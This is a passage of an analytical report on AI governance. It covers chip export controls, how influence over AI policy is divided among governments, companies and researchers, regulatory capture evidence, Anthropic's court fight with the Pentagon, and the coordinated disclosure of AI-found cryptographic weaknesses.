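Chip controls are therefore closer to CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies kept advanced technology from the Soviet bloc until 1994. CoCom tried to preserve a military lead. It probably slowed Soviet computing, but it did not make the Soviet Union accept inspections, and nobody expected it to. The nuclear comparison is useful mainly because it shows that chip controls give buyers no way to earn access by accepting checks.

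The Chinese commentators cited by Asia Times say more curbs will only push China towards self-sufficiency. Suppliers of nuclear technology faced the same problem with India, which built more of its own equipment after they stopped supplying it. If China becomes self-sufficient, the United States will have used up its leverage without getting anything in return.

### Trading chips for safety

In a "chips for safety" deal, the United States would ease export controls in return for Chinese safety measures. The best argument for it is that chips are probably the most valuable thing Washington can offer, and they lose value as an offer as Chinese manufacturers improve. Beijing objects to safety proposals that could stop it catching up, so easing the controls might also persuade it that American concern about safety is sincere. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly offered peaceful technology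 in return for inspection, and most of the world accepted it.

Singer thinks the United States should reject any such deal, as it did in 2024. He considers a broad end to the AI competition neither realistic nor desirable, and would limit the talks to extreme risks that both countries want to prevent. He thinks China should test whether its models could help with biological weapons for its own protection, and that rewarding it for doing so would encourage it to withhold other safety measures until it was rewarded for those too.

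There is also the practical objection that a government can withdraw a promise in a day, and the seller cannot then take back chips it has delivered. A Chinese company that bought 9,600 of the newer chips and then abandoned its safety commitments could still complete between three and four training runs of 10²⁶ operations a year. The 1994 deal with North Korea avoided part of this problem by delivering fuel oil in instalments, but it still collapsed. Inspectors cannot yet verify most AI safety measures, so the United States might not discover that China had broken its commitments.

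Renting computing power to Chinese developers would be much safer than selling them chips. The United States could let them use chips in a third country as long as outside evaluators could test the resulting models, and cut off access if the testing stopped. Chinese companies might well refuse, because they would have to expose valuable work to foreigners. American critics would object that even temporary access helps a rival train better models, which it could keep after the access ended. But renting is the only form of the trade that the seller can stop quickly, and the November rule restricts it.

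## How influence is divided among governments, firms and researchers, 2023–2026

The US government can stop Nvidia from selling a chip to a Chinese company, but in February 2026 it could not get Anthropic to drop two restrictions from a contract. People debating who controls AI often conflate four things: attending the meetings, owning the chips and models, changing the wording of a rule, and being able to refuse. These don't always go together, since a delegate can attend every session without changing anything, and a company with thousands of chips can fail to get a clause removed from a law.

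### Who is in the room

The most quoted figures on participation come from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI. It counted how many of seven non-UN AI initiatives each country had joined. The initiatives were the OECD principles, the G20 principles, the Global Partnership on AI's ministerial declaration, a G7 ministers' statement, the drafting group for the Council of Europe's convention, the Bletchley declaration and the Seoul declaration. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States had joined all seven, and 118 countries had joined none.

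| UN regional group | Countries | In none of the seven | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 48 | 89% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 | 81% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 76% |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 | 4% |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 | 0% |

The count of seven mostly reflects which initiatives were sampled. Only G7 members could join a statement by G7 ministers, so no other country could have joined every initiative in the sample. The figure of 118 is more reliable, but it partly reflects who was invited, since the hosts chose who came to Bletchley and Seoul. The advisory body also left out UNESCO's ethics Recommendation, which was much more widely adopted.

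The number of initiatives a country has joined is a poor measure of its power. China had joined only two of the seven, the G20 principles and the Bletchley Declaration, so by that measure it would rank well below Italy.

Many more countries attend international AI governance talks now than in 2024. The UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) described 118 countries as not engaged in major discussions on governing AI, but that count was out of date within a week. In July 2026, five days after the report was published, the UN Dialogue opened in Geneva with delegations from 163 countries. If they all came from UN member states, at most 30 members were absent, so at least 88 of the 118 must have attended.

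More of the written material now also comes from outside the rich countries. Aneja and Gupta report that Asia and Africa supplied more than half of the written suggestions for the Dialogue, and that civil society sent more than any other group. But they argue that putting officials, executives and campaigners in one room does not remove the differences in power between them. UNCTAD (2025), the UN's trade and development body, had similarly argued that most developing countries have a large stake in AI's future but little influence over its direction.

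Attendance can reveal little about a country's influence, as the United States shows. Aneja and Gupta call it absent from the Dialogue, while Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report that a senior adviser from the White House science office gave a speech. Sending a working-level official let the American government put its view on record without committing itself to much, and its absence from the higher-level discussions hardly reduced its influence over AI.

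Company leaders have also gained more direct access to heads of government. In June 2026 France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Salesforce, Meta and the French developer Mistral to the G7 summit, where they discussed regulation and infrastructure with leaders over lunch. In July the ITU launched an AI for Good Global Commission of about 44 people. Its members include the presidents or prime ministers of Rwanda, Estonia and Singapore, the chief executives of Nvidia and Amazon, and senior people from Microsoft, Google and Anthropic.

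The commission's first priority is connecting the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. This is a good cause, and it would also bring the commission's corporate members new customers. Their executives have no say, by vote or treaty, over any country's laws, but they have access that a small AI company or a trade union would find very hard to get.

### Who has the chips and the models

The UN Panel reports that in 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15% and the rest of the world had 10%. *UN's first global AI science panel* (The Next Web, 2026) restated these figures as two countries holding roughly 90% of the compute behind the leading AI systems.

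The figures record where clusters are, so a Chinese developer that rents chips in Malaysia adds to Malaysia's share. They also miss unreported clusters, which probably matters most for China and for military sites. The gap is too wide for these errors to change which country comes first, but saying that two governments control 90% goes a little further than the data support.

Smaller countries can have more leverage than their share of computing power suggests. The Netherlands has few large computing clusters, but it can affect the global supply of chips because ASML, which makes chipmaking equipment, is Dutch.

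Companies' share of AI model development is even larger than the United States' share of computing. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of statistics from Stanford University's HAI institute, counts 95 notable models in 2025. Companies made 87 of them (91.6%), while universities made one alone and five more with companies. OpenAI (19), Google (12) and Alibaba (11) made over 40% of the total.

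The research group Epoch AI picks the models by hand for technical advances, historical importance or many citations, so its list is not complete. It also keeps adding models. Stanford HAI credits 50 of the 2025 models to the United States and 30 to China, while the Panel counts 59 and 35. Industry's share is about 91% in both counts.

Universities have almost disappeared from the list because large training runs cost too much. By a rough calculation, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 29,000 H100 chips for 100 days. At the 2025 price of around $31,000 each, the chips alone would cost about $900 million. Renting them at an assumed $2 an hour each would cost about $140 million, still far more than a university department could raise for one experiment.

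Universities can study models built by others, but developers disclose less than they used to. According to Stanford HAI, developers withheld the training code for 80 of 95 models and made it fully open for four. Several of the largest developers no longer publish how large their models or training datasets are. Outside researchers can still test how these models behave, but would struggle to explain that behavior.

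China leads in the number of AI papers, citations and patent grants, and had 41 of the 100 most-cited papers of 2024. Companies still use ideas from published papers, but publishing does not let researchers decide when a model is released or what safeguards it has.

### What company money does to research

The shift towards industry began well before ChatGPT. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson documented it in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023). The share of new American AI PhDs going into industry rose from about 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020, and industry's share of the largest models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. The 2025 counts suggest that the trend has not reversed since.

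Companies also pay for work inside universities. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla examined the funding of computer science professors at four leading North American universities. More than half of the professors whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. That share may not hold for all the professors, because those who publish their funding may differ from those who don't.

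Company grants more plausibly harm research by influencing which subjects are studied than by changing conclusions. Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that industry funding has skewed AI research towards commercial uses and away from effects on society. A student choosing between two projects may pick the one with free computing, even if nobody has asked for a favourable result. A grant does not prove that a researcher changed a conclusion, because companies have reason to fund people whose work already interests them, as Nvidia would with a professor who studies chip design.

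### Who changes the wording

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) makes the standard case for worrying about regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules meant to restrain it. It argues that officials who know they lack expertise ask the people who have it, and that in AI those people mostly work for companies with a stake in the answer. Capture can happen this way without bribery or bad faith.

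*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Kevin Wei and colleagues, examines how regulatory capture works in practice through interviews with 17 experts on American AI policy. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies steer officials towards some problems and away from others. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence through academics, and nine mentioned control over information. The experts worried mainly that capture would produce weak rules or none.

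Interviews like these are good for finding possible channels of influence but cannot measure how often companies use them. With only 17 interviewees, choosing a few different people could also have changed the order of the list.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) takes a more relaxed view of the technology companies. It argues that they have rarely lobbied for rules to shut out competitors in recent decades, and that a central AI regulator would also face pressure from many other groups, including teachers, doctors, lawyers and the media. The point about other groups is a good one, but the companies' lobbying record does not answer the worry of Wei's interviewees, because a company that wants no rules at all has no need to seek ones that hurt its rivals.

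Lobbying records show how much companies spend trying to influence officials. OpenSecrets, a non-profit that compiles American filings, counted 648 companies lobbying on AI in 2024, up from 458 a year earlier. OpenAI's spending rose from $260,000 to $1.76 million. The filings list the subjects and bills a company lobbied on but need not include its position, so they can't show whether its spending changed a bill or whether it got the outcome it wanted.

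Comparing a company's requests with the final text of a law helps show how much influence the company had. In 2022 OpenAI sent EU officials a paper, obtained by *Time* magazine the following year, arguing that the AI Act should not automatically classify general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk. The final Act did not do so. However, other companies had asked for the same thing, and lawmakers also added separate duties for general-purpose models, which OpenAI had not requested. The evidence is consistent with OpenAI having some influence over one provision and much less over the law as a whole.

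Evidence of developers' influence on the EU's code of practice for these models, finished in July 2025, is also mixed. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained in *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025) that developers had their own workshops with the experts drafting the code, while around a thousand other participants had much less access. Despite opposition from rights groups, later drafts moved large-scale discrimination from the risks every developer had to assess to a list of risks to consider. But the final code still expected outside evaluation of the riskiest models in most cases, and Meta objected to the code and did not sign it.

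A rule that matches a company's request does not prove that the company caused it. Officials may have already agreed with the company, or a government worried about its own AI industry may have pushed for the same change. New York's cut to the fines in its AI bill is also hard to attribute, because it helped developers but was part of a deal with the governor.

### What people write to regulators

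The largest recent study of written submissions gives a surprising result. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected comments on 40 proposed AI rules and requests for information from ten American federal agencies. They started with 13,698 comments, removed mostly very short ones, and used software to pull the citations out of the remaining 2,664. They then compared comments of equal length. Their model gives these figures for a comment of typical length:

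| Who wrote the comment | Expected citations |
|---|---|
| Universities | 9.6 |
| Civil society | 9.3 |
| Government bodies | 8.6 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 6.7 |
| Businesses | 4.0 |
| Individuals | 2.5 |

In public comments, universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. If companies were burying regulators in technical material, they should be near the top in citations. Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little support to the idea that companies capture regulators through information. They also see a contradiction between companies' lower citation rate and their calls for evidence-based policy.

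That second criticism is somewhat hasty. A developer can offer something more useful than a citation, such as unpublished results from its own tests, which this method would not count. Businesses can also leave the legal work to trade associations, which cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual companies did.

Commenters sometimes cited their own organisation's material, and 38 of the 779 made 55% of those references. The 38 included 13 civil society groups, ten businesses and nine universities, so heavy self-citation isn't limited to industry. But 64% of the in-house research that businesses cited had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38% for universities.

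The study measures what people submitted, which regulators may have ignored. Love, whose research Tran and colleagues review, examined 854 federal rules and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cite a comment to explain why they rejected it, which helps them in court. Companies also have channels that leave no public record, such as private meetings, and a regulator might learn more from one of those than from a heavily footnoted comment.

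### Refusing the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best-documented case of an AI company refusing a government. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

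That autumn the Pentagon asked for a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those on surveillance and on lethal attacks without human control. It had no technical way to enforce them and could not directly see what the Pentagon did with Claude. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to carry out such attacks, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible.

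On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, called these concerns understandable but gave Anthropic until the 27th to accept. He said he would designate it a supply-chain risk if it refused, a label meant for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage government systems. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act, which would treat the company as essential to national security, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

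Anthropic refused on 26 February. A day later Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. The Pentagon formalized the designation on 3 March and then ordered staff to remove Claude within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company on almost every claim on 27 August. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, which the First Amendment forbids, and had not given the company a proper chance to respond first. By then, government lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody can fully inspect, and were arguing only that the Pentagon could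 not trust the company.

On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other law. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that two of the three judges found "ample support" for the designation. They held that weighing the risks of a new technology was Hegseth's job and that he had violated neither the statute nor the Constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

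Both rulings could stand in November because they dealt with separate designations, but they differ on how far judges should trust an official who invokes national security. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

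The Pentagon's best argument is that elected governments should decide how to fight wars, and that an army that depends on a supplier's permission could lose a tool in the middle of a battle. Anthropic's best argument is that a seller may decline to sell something for a use it considers unsafe, and the buyer can go elsewhere. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. The disagreement is therefore over whether the government was choosing a supplier or punishing a critic. The ban on defence contractors doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military, looks much more like punishment.

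Anthropic kept its two restrictions but lost the Pentagon as a customer. It gave the appeals court evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. It could not stop the Pentagon from finding another model for the same purposes, and Hegseth had already told the company that other suppliers had never raised its concerns. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but refusals by individual companies will do little to limit military AI unless their competitors refuse too.

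Later refusals may have more serious consequences for companies. On 5 June Trump signed a memorandum that, according to Tanner and colleagues, orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. But the government also has reasons to be careful about cutting companies off. Lin noted that officials kept negotiating with Anthropic after calling the company a security risk and were still discussing work with its newer model, Mythos.

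### Telling one government first

In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic cooperated with the US government on disclosing security weaknesses. The companies announced on the 5th that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography protecting the internet while testing unreleased models (OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026). They had promptly told the government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

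The case for this secrecy is strong. Security researchers normally tell a software maker about a flaw in private and wait for a repair before publishing. These weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so no single company can repair them, and all users of the affected methods have to switch to newer ones. Publishing an attack before they switch would help criminals and spies. Both companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat and did not affect the newer American standards, which they planned to adopt in their own systems by mid-2027.

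But the arrangement gave Washington an advantage. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that on 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) called for faster upgrades and cited private disclosures from AI companies. The NSA protects American networks but also intercepts foreign communications, so it can benefit from weaknesses that other countries have not fixed. The Record reported that the United States had briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. A bank in Brazil or Kenya had to rely on public statements that did not name the weak algorithms when deciding how urgently to act.

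Outside researchers had a much larger part that July, when Anthropic described earlier results in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), than in December, when they had no attack to run or proof to read. The July results were attacks on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and on a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher. They affected no system in use. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone could check the HAWK attack by running the code and seeing whether it recovered the secret keys. For subtler results, a computer can check a proof, but human experts often have to confirm that it proves the right statement.

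Secrecy also made the public message harder to manage. Caputo and colleagues describe a week of seemingly mixed warnings that confused even security experts, and cryptocurrencies fell sharply. Officials and companies then issued coordinated statements, and one official said, "The world is not ending." This was probably true, but the public had to trust the people who had decided what to withhold.

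| | Pentagon contract | Cryptography findings |
|---|---|---|
| What the company withheld | Permission for two uses of Claude | Attack methods and discovery dates |
| US government's position | Opposed the company and penalised it | Took part in deciding what to disclose |
| Cost to the company | The Pentagon's business and a long court case | No public penalty |
| Who could check its reasons | Judges, from a written record | The US government and any agencies it briefed |
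| Position in early December | Restrictions kept, rehearing requested | Methods still secret |

Companies can evidently withhold a great deal when the most powerful government affected agrees with them, but their position is much weaker when it doesn't. Most other governments had little part in either decision. They can still refuse to buy a product, as Mottley proposed in Barbados, but refusing gives them no right to learn about a weakness in encryption they already use.

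### When researchers have changed an outcome

One of the clearest examples is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The software was wrong for 21% to 35% of darker-skinned women and for less than 1% of lighter-skinned men.

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies from the first study had released new versions and cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not tested, misclassified 31% and 23% of darker-skinned women. The comparison covered only five companies and was not a controlled experiment, but the difference is hard to explain if publicity had no effect.

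Researchers also helped shape SB 53, California's frontier AI law. After vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, the governor asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment to advise on a replacement. Their 2025 report favoured public transparency, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, and SB 53 included all three. However, the governor had chosen the advisers, and Li had publicly opposed the vetoed bill and founded an AI company, so they may have given him good reasons for a law he already wanted.

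Famous researchers have had less influence when no decision-maker wanted their advice. In March 2023 Yoshua Bengio and thousands of others signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months. No major developer did so, though the letter may have helped build support for the Bletchley summit.

Buolamwini and Gebru could test the products without permission, and the companies could fix the problem cheaply without giving up the product. Many researchers now lack both advantages. A researcher who thinks a frontier model is too dangerous to release needs access before release and is asking the company to give up far more. Independent cryptographers were in a better position in late November because they could study the theoretical attack on newer encryption standards that Anthropic had published, and they told the public that it was not practical.

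### Experts on company payrolls

One argument for excluding company employees from official advice is that AI developers already control much of the evidence about their models. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that developers largely design the tests of their own models, and that government experts mostly see the data developers choose to share. If those developers' employees also help write the official assessment, a company can influence both the evidence and the account that governments read. This is why four company employees on a panel of 40 attracted attention.

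This can cause harm even if an employee never lies. Suppose an engineer on an advisory panel knows that her company's filter fails in Swahili but has signed a confidentiality agreement. She can say nothing or suggest that the panel study another subject first, and the other panelists might never know to ask about the failure.

Including company employees gives a panel access to some important facts that are available only inside the companies. The cryptography findings came from unreleased models, so no outside panel could have reported them first. Company experts can also tell a regulator when a proposed test would be easy to pass or would measure the wrong thing. A panel that excluded all of them would avoid one source of bias but would probably make more technical mistakes.

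Firms' interests do not always favour weaker limits. Amodei's argument that Claude was unfit for autonomous weapons rested partly on Anthropic's own testing. It put a $200 million agreement at risk, but it also suited a company that markets itself as careful. Outsiders would have needed the test results to judge how strong the technical argument was.

Gebru's career supports both sides. While working at Microsoft, she co-wrote the study that exposed the failures of Microsoft's software, so an employer's interests don't always determine a researcher's findings. Two years later she left Google after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google said she had resigned, and she said it had fired her. A company that has tolerated criticism for years can still stop it when it involves a more valuable product.

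Experts employed by companies bring needed knowledge but also a conflict of interest, so it is sensible to limit what they decide. They can explain how training works, answer questions and correct errors in a draft. Other people should choose the topics and write the findings on products made by the experts' employers. An advisory body could also publish its members' interests, which the UN is not required to do for its Panel, and ask members to say when confidentiality prevents them from answering.
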